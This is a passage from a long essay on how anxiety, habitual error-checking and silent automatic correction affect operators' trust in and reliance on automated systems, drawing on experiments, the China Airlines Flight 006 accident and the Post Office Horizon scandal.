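Anxiety may make an operator misjudge an automated system even when she is wide awake. Suppose the night operator hears an odd noise from a bearing at four in the morning, and the engineer does not answer the phone. She may take her unease as a sign that the oil controller is dangerous, trust it less and work the valve by hand. Or she may doubt herself and leave the valve to the controller even when she has good reason to step in.

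Both could happen at once, because the first prediction is mainly about trust and the second is about reliance. In Lee and Moray's model, operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, anxiety lowers an operator's trust from 0.8 to 0.6 and her self-confidence from 0.7 to 0.3. Her trust now exceeds her self-confidence by 0.3 instead of 0.1, so she is more likely to leave the controller in charge even though she trusts it less than before.

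### Anxiety and trust

People often judge something by how they feel about it, and they can mistake a mood that has another cause for a reaction to the thing itself. Psychologists call this *affect as information*. It would lead an anxious person to see an unfamiliar machine as less trustworthy.

Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020), in *Scared to Trust?*, looked for this in a driving simulator at Ulm University in Germany. Their 47 participants answered questionnaires about their personality and current mood. They then learned about a car that could drive itself on the motorway, practised driving by hand, and took a test drive of about five minutes, mostly with the automation on. The car overtook other vehicles and once prompted the participant to take over because of road works. Afterwards the participants rated their trust in the car.

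People who were more anxious beforehand trusted the car less, with a correlation of −0.40. Differences in anxiety therefore account for about 16% of the variation in trust. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to −0.62.

Kraus and colleagues also concluded that anxiety explains why people with low self-esteem trusted the car less. They estimated the effect of self-esteem on trust through anxiety at 0.25, which is the figure their correlations give if self-esteem affects trust only through a person's emotional state. If self-esteem can also affect trust in other ways, the same correlations give about 0.18. Among people with equal self-esteem, the correlation between anxiety and trust weakens to about −0.24, and a sample of 47 is too small to distinguish that from zero.

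The researchers did not make anyone anxious, so something else, such as a dislike of new situations, could have caused both the anxiety and the low trust. They also measured anxiety before introducing the automated car, by asking participants how they felt at that moment, so someone might have been anxious about the laboratory or an exam the next day. The result fits the idea that people mistake a general mood for a judgement of the machine, but it does not show what happens when the machine itself frightens them.

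Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *More Than a Feeling*, a study in which a humanoid household robot approached each participant twice. Anxiety helped explain the link between people's general willingness to trust automation and their initial trust in this robot.

Both studies were about first encounters. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which mood affected trust most at the beginning and less as people saw more of the system's performance. The night operator has worked with her controller for months, so her anxiety may affect her trust in it less. The driving study also didn't measure reliance, because participants switched the automation on when the experimenters told them to.

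### Anxiety and self-confidence

*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) provides the main evidence for the second prediction, from eight experiments on advice. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, 102 students in the first experiment guessed strangers' weights from photographs and could earn a dollar for a close guess. Some then watched a frightening clip from a mountaineering film, and the others watched a clip of fish on a coral reef. Before a second round of guesses, 90% of the frightened students asked to see someone else's advice, compared with 72% of the others. The frightened students also reported less self-confidence.

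In the third experiment, 79 people listened to the theme from *Psycho* or to Handel before solving a difficult mathematics problem. Each received the same handwritten advice, supposedly from someone who had already done the task. In the *Psycho* group, 68% took the advice, compared with 41% in the Handel group.

These differences are large but imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 percentage points in the first experiment and about 6 to 48 in the third.

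In their other experiments, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer found that anxious people took more advice because they were less confident in themselves. Anxiety also impaired their ability to process information, but this did not account for the extra advice taking. Anger did not have the same effect, so the cause was not negative emotion in general.

In the last four experiments, anxious people did not distinguish between good and bad advice, or between advisers with and without a conflict of interest. For an operator, this would be more serious than a general tendency to defer, which helps if her program is usually right. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad will also follow the program in the unusual cases where it does badly.

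People do not distinguish very sharply between good and bad advisers, even when nobody has made them anxious. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality.

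The 2012 experiments differ from the operator's situation. The advice came from people rather than a machine, and the anxiety came from a film, music or a writing exercise rather than from the decision itself. The participants also had no special skill at guessing weights, so it was sensible for them to ask for help. In one respect the findings are more worrying for someone working alone, because an anxious student could ask for another person's opinion, while a night operator whose engineer does not answer can consult only the diagnostic program.

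### How reliable is the 2012 paper?

As far as two of the three authors know, nobody can now check these results against the original data. Many Co-Authors, a project that collects information on the data behind Francesca Gino's joint papers, asked Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer about each of the eight experiments. Both said they do not have the data needed to reproduce any of them. They also said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five, including the two whose figures appear above, and that they did not know whether she was involved in the other three.

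This matters because an 18-month investigation by Harvard Business School determined that Gino had committed academic misconduct, according to The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper. The allegations, which Gino denies, concerned at least four other studies. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in Gino's lawsuit against it, but emphasised that he had not determined whether she committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked him to reconsider one claim, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim against her is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

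People usually believe a surprising experiment because somebody could check it. With the anxiety paper's data missing, the only way to check is to repeat the experiment. This doesn't show that the paper is fraudulent. It was not among the papers in the Harvard case, although one of those also dates from 2012.

No independent replication of the eight experiments appears to have been published, but later researchers have sometimes treated the result as settled. For example, *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites it as a finding, and gives the intermediate step as self-esteem rather than self-confidence. The two differ, since an operator can think well of herself in general and still doubt that she can hold the oil temperature by hand.

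People who doubt themselves probably do lean more on advice, and other research supports this half of the argument. Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich, in *Some people heed advice less than others*, report three studies with 793 people in all. People high in agency (roughly, assertiveness and drive) took less advice because they thought themselves more competent. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes people's neglect of advice to confidence in their own first answer combined with little trust in the advice. The doubtful steps are that passing anxiety causes enough self-doubt to change what people do, and that it stops them telling good advice from bad.

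### Putting people under stress

A better test is to make people anxious and then count how often they follow an automated system. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, did this with 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, nearly all of them on active military duty. Half took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unfriendly judges. The other half did a milder version.

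The procedure raised the stressed group's scores by nearly ten points on an anxiety questionnaire that runs from 20 to 80. The other group's scores did not rise. The stressed group also had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva.

Everyone then did 100 trials in which they chose which of three numbers came next in a sequence. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw the answer of an "AI partner", and could then change their own. Two partners alternated every ten trials. One was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but McGuire and Bernkopf had told participants to expect about 90% from both. Each correct answer earned 40 cents, but only half the participants knew this. Reliance meant switching to the partner's answer after a disagreement.

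Stress had no significant overall effect on reliance, but stressed participants rated both partners as more trustworthy. McGuire and Bernkopf had predicted more reliance and no change in trust. The higher ratings also conflict with the driving study, in which anxious people trusted the automation less.

McGuire and Bernkopf write in their abstract that stress affected reliance on the better partner, but this claim rests on an exploratory analysis of the 63 men. Stress made men rely less on the better partner only if they did not know about the money. This result comes from one subgroup and was found after the main analysis showed no effect, so it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

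With about 40 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed one of 0.3. The lack of an overall effect therefore does not prove that anxiety is harmless.

The experiment also could not have shown over-reliance. Participants and partners disagreed on 56% of trials. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly across the wrong answers, participants alone were right only about half the time. When they disagreed with the less accurate partner, the partner would have been right 50% of the time and the participant 33%. Participants would therefore have done best by always following either partner, and any increase in reliance would have been an improvement. An operator who knows her plant well, however, can lose a good judgement by deferring to the system.

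In one experiment, sixty participants trained for four hours on a simulated process plant and then ran it for four more, in both noisy and quiet conditions. They had some control over how much the automation did, and they chose higher levels under noise. This helped protect their performance, so they relied on the automation more but did not over-rely on it. Noise makes work harder without necessarily making anyone anxious, so the participants may have delegated for the same reason as Victor Riley's students, who used an automatic aid more when they had more to do.

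Two other experiments used simulations of this kind to study social stress, and found no loss of performance. In *Effects of social stress on performance and strain* (Peifer, Sauer and Antoni, 2020), 51 male students ran a simulation for two hours. Social stress raised their cortisol and heart rate but did not change their performance. The researchers suggest that keeping up their performance was physically taxing. But the students did not report feeling more strained, so the results may reveal little about anxiety as an operator would experience it.

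The other experiment more closely resembled the social position of a lone operator. In *Human and machine-induced social stress in complex work environments*, Thuillard, Audergon and colleagues (2023) trained 90 students for more than two hours to run a space station's life-support system. Some were then told that their performance was inadequate and were shut out of a chat they believed the rest of the group was using. The criticism and exclusion came from a person for some of these students and from the machine for others.

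Neither version affected performance, mood or self-esteem. Thuillard and colleagues had expected the stressed participants to protect their main tasks and neglect secondary ones, such as confirming transmissions, but this did not happen. Because self-esteem did not fall, the experiment provides little evidence about what operators do once they begin to doubt themselves. Criticism and exclusion during a single experiment may not be enough to cause such doubt, at least in paid volunteers who can go home afterwards. In both experiments the researchers measured how well people ran the system, and good performance could hide a change in how much they relied on it.

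### Checking often and learning little

Anxiety might change what an operator looks at rather than how much she defers to the system. In 2007 Michael Eysenck and colleagues proposed *attentional control theory*, which holds that the goals of a task compete for a person's attention with whatever stands out in the surroundings. Anxiety increases the influence of the surroundings. An anxious person looks for threats, and finds it harder to ignore distractions or to move deliberately from one task to another. She can often make up for this with extra effort, so anxiety should make her less efficient before it makes her results worse. That would fit the findings of bodily strain without loss of performance.

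On this theory, the night operator who is worried about the oil may check its temperature every minute and forget about the pumps. Repeated checks of one instrument are much less useful than the same number spread across different instruments, so counting her checks would make her seem more vigilant than she is.

Suppose the noise from the bearing makes her think there is a 10% chance that the oil is overheating. The screen shows 45 °C, as it would if the oil were fine. But suppose it would also show this in 20% of cases of overheating, because the sensor had failed. These figures are invented. The table shows how the chance of overheating changes with each check that finds a normal temperature, assuming the thermometer on the pipe would detect 95% of cases.

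| Evidence so far | Chance that the oil is overheating |
|---|---|
| Noise from the bearing | 10% |
| One look at the screen | 2.2% |
| Ten more looks at the screen | 2.2% |
| A walk to the thermometer | 0.1% |

Her first look at the screen is useful, but she can't learn from the next ten whether the sensor has failed, because a failed sensor would keep giving the same reading. If she is still worried, she is right to want another check, but only the walk provides new evidence. Anxiety may also make her less likely to take the walk, since she would have to leave the screen she is afraid to stop watching. In the extreme case, compulsive checking, people keep repeating checks that don't resolve their doubt.

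McGuire and Bernkopf set up eye tracking but did not report where people looked, so the idea that a worried operator checks narrowly is still inferred from the theory. Some evidence also suggests that anxious people don't look for more information at all. In a study reported by PsyPost (2022), people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression sought slightly less information, though the relationship was weak and many anxious people did look for it.

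That study also compared people with different levels of symptoms, so its results may not apply to someone who is only temporarily anxious. *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* reports that sudden stress made people worse at decisions under uncertainty, but that those with a more anxious temperament may have decided better under stress. An employer therefore cannot assume that an operator who worries a lot will cope badly with an emergency.

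McGuire and Bernkopf's results are slight evidence that stress can interfere with learning about a system. Stressed men who did not know that correct answers earned money relied on the better partner only 10 percentage points more than on the poorer one, compared with 27 points for stressed men who knew. McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that stress may have made the unmotivated men worse at noticing how accurate each partner was. If so, the men who had a reason to pay attention made up for this, as attentional control theory would predict. The night operator has much more than 40 cents at stake, but she rarely finds out whether her program was right, so she has few results to learn from however hard she tries.

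### Does it matter what the operator fears?

The findings might fit together better if the effect of anxiety depended on what it was about. An operator may fear that the system will fail, that she will make a mistake, or that other people will blame her. If so, one would expect something like this:

| What she fears | Likely effect on her judgement | Likely effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The controller will fail | She trusts the controller less | Falls |
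| She will make a mistake | She is less confident in herself | Rises |
| Others will blame her | Her estimates stay the same, but one kind of error costs her more | Depends on which error people would blame her for |

Blame could make an operator rely on the program more or less. In the earlier disagreement over pump 2, there was a 32% chance that the pump was failing, so stopping it made sense if running a faulty pump did more than about twice as much harm as stopping a healthy one. If managers reprimand operators for needless stops but accept the program's healthy reading as an excuse for running a faulty pump, the operator has less reason to stop. If the reprimand makes a needless stop twice as bad for her, she will stop the pump only if running a faulty one would do more than about four times as much harm as stopping a healthy one, not counting the reprimand. If managers had instead recently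 disciplined a colleague for trusting the program, she might stop the pump too readily.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and existing results only partly fit it. In the driving study, people with low self-esteem were more anxious and trusted the automation less. If self-doubt simply made people turn to machines, they might have been expected to trust it more. The explanation could still hold if self-doubt lowers trust but lowers self-confidence even more, as in the example at the start of this section, but Kraus and colleagues did not measure whether people relied on the car.

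The stress test in front of judges ought to make people anxious about themselves, so on this hypothesis it should have increased reliance, but it did not in McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment. Participants may have stopped worrying about their own ability once the judges had gone, or the effect may have been too small to detect. The 2012 experiments also fit the hypothesis poorly, because participants took more advice after watching a film or hearing music that had nothing to do with the adviser, the task or blame. If those results are sound, anxiety can lower self-confidence whatever people are anxious about.

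None of these experiments varied what people were anxious about and then measured how much they relied on an automated system. None compared anxious operators working alone with those who had a colleague. We therefore cannot yet say whether the night operator's anxiety will make her rely on the controller more or less, even if we know exactly what she is afraid of.

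## What does the habit of correcting errors do to an operator's judgement?

Correcting errors is part of every shift. The night operator rereads her log entries and adjusts the oil controller when it drifts, but the controller also makes corrections that she never sees. She therefore learns of many of her own errors and few of the system's. This can mislead her when something goes wrong and she has to decide whether she or the system caused it.

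### Catching one's own errors

Psychologists distinguish a *slip*, in which someone intends the right action but does something else, from a *mistaken plan*, which someone carries out as intended. If the operator means to stop pump 1 but presses the button for pump 2, she has made a slip. If she stops pump 2 because she wrongly thinks it is the noisy one, her plan was mistaken.

In *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), Abigail Sellen sorted nearly 600 errors from a diary study by how people had noticed them. Either the action looked or felt wrong, its result did, or an obstacle stopped the person from going on, as when a key does not fit a lock. A mistaken plan is harder to catch because the action looks and feels right, so the person has to wait for a bad result or an obstacle. The diaries can't show what share of their errors people catch, because people could record only the errors they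 noticed.

Carl Martin Allwood avoided that problem in 1984 by recording students as they thought aloud while solving statistics problems. The students caught slips in their calculations much more often than errors in their choice of method. Sometimes they suspected something was wrong but could not find the error. Dieter Zapf and James Reason later treated detecting an error and explaining it as separate steps. For example, the night operator can see that the oil is too hot without knowing why.

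According to *Human Error Types*, a set of unsigned notes, people catch between 75% and 95% of their errors in well-practised actions, with an average of 86%. Suppose the operator makes 80 slips and 20 mistaken plans, and each check of her work catches 86% of the remaining slips but none of the mistaken plans. The first check leaves about 11 slips and the second about two, but all 20 mistaken plans remain. Real people catch some of their mistaken plans, but the example shows why a second check helps less than the first. If the operator plans to stop pump 2 because she wrongly believes it is the noisy one, the plan will still look sensible when she checks it.

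Someone who does not share the operator's belief can notice the error. In aviation incident reports, air traffic control had to intervene in most cases where pilots had forgotten a step or followed a mistaken plan. The night operator has no one else to catch such errors.

Nuclear plants teach workers a self-checking routine called *stop, think, act, review*, or STAR. The worker pauses before touching a control, confirms that it is the right one, and works out what should happen. She then acts and compares the result with her prediction.

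Predicting the result of an action helps the operator catch a mistaken plan only if she predicts its effect on the original problem. For example, the diagnostic program might wrongly advise her to stop pump 2 to end a noise. If she predicts only that pump 2 will stop, she will find nothing wrong when she reviews the result. If she predicts that the noise will stop, she will realise when it continues that she has stopped the wrong pump.

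The evidence for STAR is mostly indirect. Plants usually teach it alongside other methods, such as having a colleague check each step, so if errors fall, it is unclear which method worked. An interview study from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau lists attention before acting and self-monitoring among 14 components of avoiding error. But interviews show what people believe helps them, and the list also includes monitoring other crew members, which a lone operator cannot do. Reminding operators to check may not be enough, since Skitka's "Verify" prompt made no difference.

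### Checking until one doubts

Checking the same thing many times can make people doubt that they checked it. Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt tested this in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003) to help explain why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder remain in doubt however often they check.

Healthy volunteers used a mouse to turn on, turn off and check three of the six gas rings on a virtual stove. They then reported which rings they had checked, and rated their confidence and how vivid and detailed their memory was. Half of them repeated the stove task 20 times with different combinations of rings, while the others did the same with virtual light bulbs. Everyone then checked the stove one final time and answered the same questions about that check.

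In two experiments, with 39 and 40 people, those who had repeatedly checked the stove remembered as accurately as before but were much less confident in their memory. The light-bulb groups did not lose confidence. A third experiment, with two groups of 20 and no first test, confirmed the result. Van den Hout and Kindt think repetition makes checking routine, so people take in less of what they see, remember each check less vividly and trust that memory less.

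In *OCD-like checking in the lab* (2017), van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues combined 28 experiments of this kind. Repeated checking lowered confidence by 0.89 standard deviations, enough to leave the average person less confident than about four in five of those who had checked something else. It also lowered accuracy by 0.34 standard deviations in the 17 experiments that reported accuracy. The original conclusion that accuracy does not suffer now looks wrong, and most of the experiments were too small to detect the drop on their own.

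Other laboratories have also found the loss of confidence. Of the 27 experiments that measured vividness, ten came from outside van den Hout's group, and on average they found about as large a loss as the rest. *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust* (Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault, 2006), one of the ten, tested 50 undergraduates using a real stove and a kitchen tap.

Earlier studies judged the accuracy of people's memories by comparing them with their instructions, not with what they had done. In a new experiment with 88 students, which van den Hout and colleagues report in the same paper, about 85% could correctly report which items they had been told to check, but fewer than half had followed the instructions exactly. Memories that the earlier studies counted as accurate may therefore not have matched what people did. The researchers suggest that the students may not have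 cared, because errors had no consequences. But if the night operator's checks have become equally careless, she is right to doubt them.

These results may not apply to a night shift. The students did 20 similar checks in about 15 minutes, whereas the operator might read the thermometer once an hour. *Repeated checking causes distrust in memory but not in attention and perception* (Dek, van den Hout and colleagues, 2010), a study of 70 healthy people, suggests that the effect may also be limited to memory. If so, the operator might doubt whether she read the thermometer at two o'clock, but not what it shows now. A written log would settle that doubt, but it would not prove that she had paid attention because, as Bainbridge warned, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

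### Overriding the system

When the night operator corrects the controller by hand, she also practises working without it. Bainbridge reported that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Because this skill fades without use, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, practise on a simulator.

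Frequent overrides give the operator some practice and show her where the controller tends to fail. But they mostly train her for small, familiar problems. Opening a valve slightly further at steady load teaches her little about what to do if the controller fails during start-up.

Overrides can also make a fault seem normal. Suppose that in January she has to open the valve two percentage points further than the controller would, and this correction grows by one point a month. By December it is 13 points, but each month's correction was only slightly larger than the last. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process at NASA *normalisation of deviance*, after engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster seals before the Challenger disaster. The operator's corrections also keep the oil at 45 °C, so managers who look only at the temperature record will not learn that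 the controller needs repair.

How much an operator does by hand may also affect her *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling events through her own actions. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, asked 43 students to inflate balloons on a screen, earning more for each pump but nothing if the balloon burst. The computer did the pumping and the students could stop it at any time. What varied was who decided how the pumping began:

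| How the pumping began | Students' rating of their control, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| The student chose the key and the moment | 5.1 |
| The computer named the key and the student chose the moment | 4.6 |
| The computer named the key and the moment | 4.1 |
| The computer began by itself | 3.8 |

The students felt less in control as the computer took over more of the start, although they could stop the pumping just as easily in every condition.

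In another experiment, 51 students received a warning before the balloon burst in 20%, 50% or 80% of trials. Their ratings of how in control they felt rose from 3.5 with the least reliable warnings to 3.9 with the most reliable. But they gave these ratings after seeing how each trial ended, so they may have felt more in control because they had done well. Chen and Zhang also cite earlier research in which reliability had the opposite effect, perhaps because that system gave false alarms instead of missing events.

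Nobody in these experiments corrected an automated system's errors. Overriding the system might restore some of the operator's sense of agency, and an operator who feels in control may be more likely to see a bad result as her own doing. If this conjecture is right, the practice that keeps her skilled also makes her more inclined to blame herself.

### When the system corrects silently

Silent correction can "camouflage" a failure, as Bainbridge put it. Suppose the power station's oil cooler is slowly clogging. The table uses invented figures to show what happens if cooling is proportional to the cooler's capacity, the valve opening, and the temperature difference between the oil and the 15 °C cooling water.

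| Cooler's remaining capacity | Valve opening | Oil temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 45 °C |
| 80% | 50% | 45 °C |
| 60% | 67% | 45 °C |
| 40% | 100% | 45 °C |
| 30% | 100% | 55 °C |
| 20% | 100% | 75 °C |

The cooler loses 60% of its capacity while the temperature on the operator's screen stays the same. Once the valve is fully open, a further loss of 20 percentage points raises the temperature by 30 °C. The operator sees a sudden failure, although the fault has been developing for months.

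Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should monitor the variables they control for unusual changes and should "fail obviously". Gradual decline is often an advantage in a human worker, because the work continues for a time, but in an automatic controller it can use up the time the operator needs to find the fault.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot countered the resulting pull to the right by turning the control wheel to the left. It could turn the wheel at most about 23 degrees and could not use the rudder, the control that the pilots' training manual recommended for this situation.

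| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Centred | Level | Three engines speed up and the fourth does not |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left | The fourth engine is about to flame out |
| 10:13:05 | About 20° left | 3° left | The aircraft is slowing down |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | About 3° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | About 23° left | Level | The aircraft is starting to roll right |
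| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | The captain is trying to regain speed |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

The aircraft then rolled over and dived. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds, and landed at San Francisco. Two people had serious injuries.

For nearly three minutes the aircraft's bank and heading looked almost normal. The main signs of trouble were the falling airspeed, which the captain was watching, and the turned control wheel, which he did not regularly scan. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. If the captain had been flying by hand, he would have had to turn the wheel himself and would probably have noticed the growing force.

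Masking does not explain why the captain missed the roll in the final 52 seconds, when the aircraft went from level to a 64-degree bank. His attitude indicator, which shows how far the aircraft is banking, was beside the airspeed indicator, but he did not notice the roll it showed until he disconnected the autopilot. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The same engine had lost thrust on two previous flights, and both had continued safely.

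In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the fault lay in poor feedback rather than in automation itself. He wrote that if the first officer had been flying by hand, he would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Norman also wrote that once the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had too little time to find the cause. The NTSB thought they had more than enough time, because they lost control more than three minutes after the engine lost thrust. Both can be right, since the autopilot was still masking the problem for most of that time.

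A colleague's remark did help in another case Norman describes. A flight engineer noticed that one fuel tank's level was dropping when it should not have been, and his comment led the captain to look around the cockpit and see that the control wheel was "cocked to the right". The autopilot had been compensating for a fuel leak that had left the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Flight 006 also had a crew of five, with three on duty, so it shows how silent correction can mislead people but not how working alone adds to the problem.

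### Whose error was it?

Silent correction can make an operator's own action look like the cause of a fault. Suppose the oil cooler is down to 60% of its capacity, so the controller has opened the valve to 67%. The operator takes over for practice and sets the valve to 40%, which has always been enough to hold the temperature at 45 °C. The oil starts to heat up and would eventually reach 65 °C. Because this follows her change to the valve, the obvious conclusion is that she made an error, although her setting would have been right if the cooler had been clean.

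Bainbridge saw that an operator who is out of practice has to wait and see what each action does. If the result is wrong, she cannot easily tell whether the process is at fault or she misjudged the action. She cannot inspect an opaque system to find out, and if she works alone, she has no one to ask whether her action was reasonable.

Habitually checking her own work could make the operator more likely to blame herself, because it gives her a long record of her own errors. Suppose she and the diagnostic program each make 50 errors, and she catches 43 of hers but learns of only five of the program's. Her own errors therefore make up about 90% of the 48 she knows about. If she judges by that record, she will assume that the next unexplained discrepancy is probably her fault.

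But the errors she has caught and corrected cannot cause a discrepancy that remains after she has checked her work. Only her seven uncaught errors and the program's 50 can. If each is equally likely to produce a discrepancy, the chance that she caused it is 7 in 57, or about 12%. Even if she has also made ten mistaken plans that checking does not reveal, the chance is only about 25%. Checking her work has made her more aware of her errors and left fewer of them uncorrected, so she may blame herself more even though she is less likely to be at fault.

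There is little evidence that people reason this way. The checking experiments show that people can come to distrust their memories, which matters when an operator is trying to remember whether they put the valve back on automatic. The experiments do not show that people then trust a machine more. In a 1988 book on everyday objects, Norman observed that people tend to blame themselves when they have trouble with badly designed devices, but he did not measure how often. Some British sub-postmasters paid to cover false shortfalls in their computerised accounts, but someone may pay without believing that the error was theirs.

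Other evidence suggests that operators are overconfident, which would lead them to blame the system too readily. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's quality-control experiment had about as much confidence in their own decisions as trust in the aid, although they made roughly twice as many errors as it did. Research on decision-making often finds overconfidence of this kind. In 1998, however, Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass found that people's willingness to blame a computer for a shared failure depended on how similar its "personality" seemed to their own, so there may be no general tendency in either direction.

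As Flight 006 rolled over, the horizon lines on the attitude indicators turned sharply, and the pilots wrongly concluded that the instruments had failed. The captain saw that all three indicators agreed and that his own showed no failure warnings. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and thought the crew had most likely become disoriented and could not believe what the instruments showed. The flight engineer decided that the other three engines had also stopped, when they were only running at low power. The NTSB thought he should have questioned that conclusion because the engines' generators were still supplying electricity.

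## What do real cases of lone operators show?

Thousands of people who ran British post offices had to decide whether they or a computer had made an error, and many paid for the error either way. Courts and a public inquiry have since examined what happened to them. Two other well-known cases are useful comparisons: a safety driver whose self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of nuclear attack was false.

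### The sub-postmasters and Horizon

Sub-postmasters run Post Office branches under contract, usually inside their own shops. Between 1999 and early 2002, the state-owned Post Office installed a computerised till and accounting system called Horizon in every branch. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office required the sub-postmaster to make up the difference.

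Some of these losses had never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, knew before the launch that the system could show false losses. Courts nevertheless convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses.

A sub-postmaster could count the cash in the drawer without relying on Horizon, but the figure to compare it with came from Horizon. In an invented example, a branch starts the week with £20,000, takes in £15,000 and pays out £12,000. It should hold £23,000, and the sub-postmaster counts £23,000. But Horizon has recorded a £2,000 deposit twice, so it shows an expected balance of £25,000. Counting the drawer again will not reveal the mistake. To find the one wrong entry, she must check hundreds of entries against her own record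 of every transaction or the records held centrally.

*Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), a High Court ruling in the sub-postmasters' lawsuit against the Post Office, lists facts that both sides accepted. The Post Office held or controlled the underlying transaction data. Horizon had no option for disputing a shortfall, so sub-postmasters who disagreed with one had to phone a helpline. They also had to declare their accounts complete before the branch could move into the next trading period, weekly at first and later every four or five weeks.

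Some people kept independent records. One claimant, Mrs Stubbs, had 27 years' experience in her branch and kept separate paper records to work out how the shortfalls could have arisen. These could help her judge Horizon, but they gave her no power to correct it. Fraser found her careful and honest, according to a passage of his judgment in a document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). He also found that the Post Office had simply asserted that she must pay, with no documents to show that anyone had investigated. The Post Office suspended her and locked her out of the branch.

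### "You are the only one"

The helpline was the main place to ask for advice. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a village branch near Banbury, called it 256 times about transactions and balancing before the Post Office suspended her in 2008. She told the inquiry that she received no meaningful help.

Many sub-postmasters complained that the helpline made them feel they were the only ones having trouble. In the 2019 judgment, Fraser recorded this as the claimants' belief, not as a finding, but the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry heard the same complaint from many people.

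If it is true that nobody else has complained, a sub-postmaster who is told so has good reason to doubt herself. Suppose she thinks a shortfall is equally likely to come from a software fault or from a mistake in her branch. If the software were faulty, there would be only a 20% chance that nobody else had complained. If the mistake were hers, nobody else would have reason to complain. Learning that nobody has should therefore lower her estimate of the chance of a software fault from 50% to 17%. But the helpline may say the same thing to every caller, and she has no way to check. If it does, the statement is not evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 50%.

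This matters because other users' experiences were the best evidence available. Around 10,000 people are now eligible for compensation, so a sub-postmaster with a false shortfall was one of many, though most did not know each other. The Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, which brought them together, did not form until 2009.

Few of the sub-postmasters worked alone. They had customers, and often assistants or relatives who helped in the branch. A husband who checks his wife's count still has to compare it with Horizon's figure, so he can confirm that the count falls short of that figure but not that the figure is right. Post Office investigators sometimes suspected employees and family members, and so did some sub-postmasters.

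### The harm

The Post Office told the inquiry of 13 people whose families say they took their own lives because of false shortfalls. Six of the 13 were former sub-postmasters. Williams had no medical evidence and could not make a definite finding about the cause, but he considered it a real possibility that the shortfalls had led to the deaths. At least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. Nineteen people, possibly including some of those 59, said they had abused alcohol.

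These figures are not rates, because people who had suffered badly were more likely to give evidence. They also don't isolate the effect of working with an unreliable system, because many of those who gave evidence went through interviews under caution, prosecution, bankruptcy or abuse from neighbours. Suicidal thoughts were also common among those who weren't prosecuted, but these people might still have lost their savings or their business.

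Martin Griffiths, who ran a branch in Ellesmere Port, had no trouble balancing his accounts until about 2009, when shortfalls began to appear. He became severely depressed. His sister tried to tell him that other people had unexplained shortfalls and had a campaign group, but he would not respond. His parents put all their savings, about £62,000, towards his repayments. He died by suicide in 2013.

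The experiments on anxiety did not settle whether worried people look for more information or less. Griffiths received information that might have changed his view of the problem, but he was too unwell to use it. However, the Post Office had also interviewed him about the losses and suspended him without pay, so his distress was not only a reaction to the unexplained losses.

Tracy Felstead was 19 and in her first job, as a counter clerk, when the Post Office investigated her over an apparent loss of £11,503.28. A court wrongly convicted her of theft. In later jobs, she made sure that someone else was present whenever she cashed up a till. Wanting a witness does not necessarily mean that she doubted her own counting.

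### Many of them suspected Horizon

People complained that Horizon was producing false data almost as soon as the Post Office installed it, and the complaints continued throughout the life of the first version and its successor. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the scandal as a case of people trusting a computer too much.

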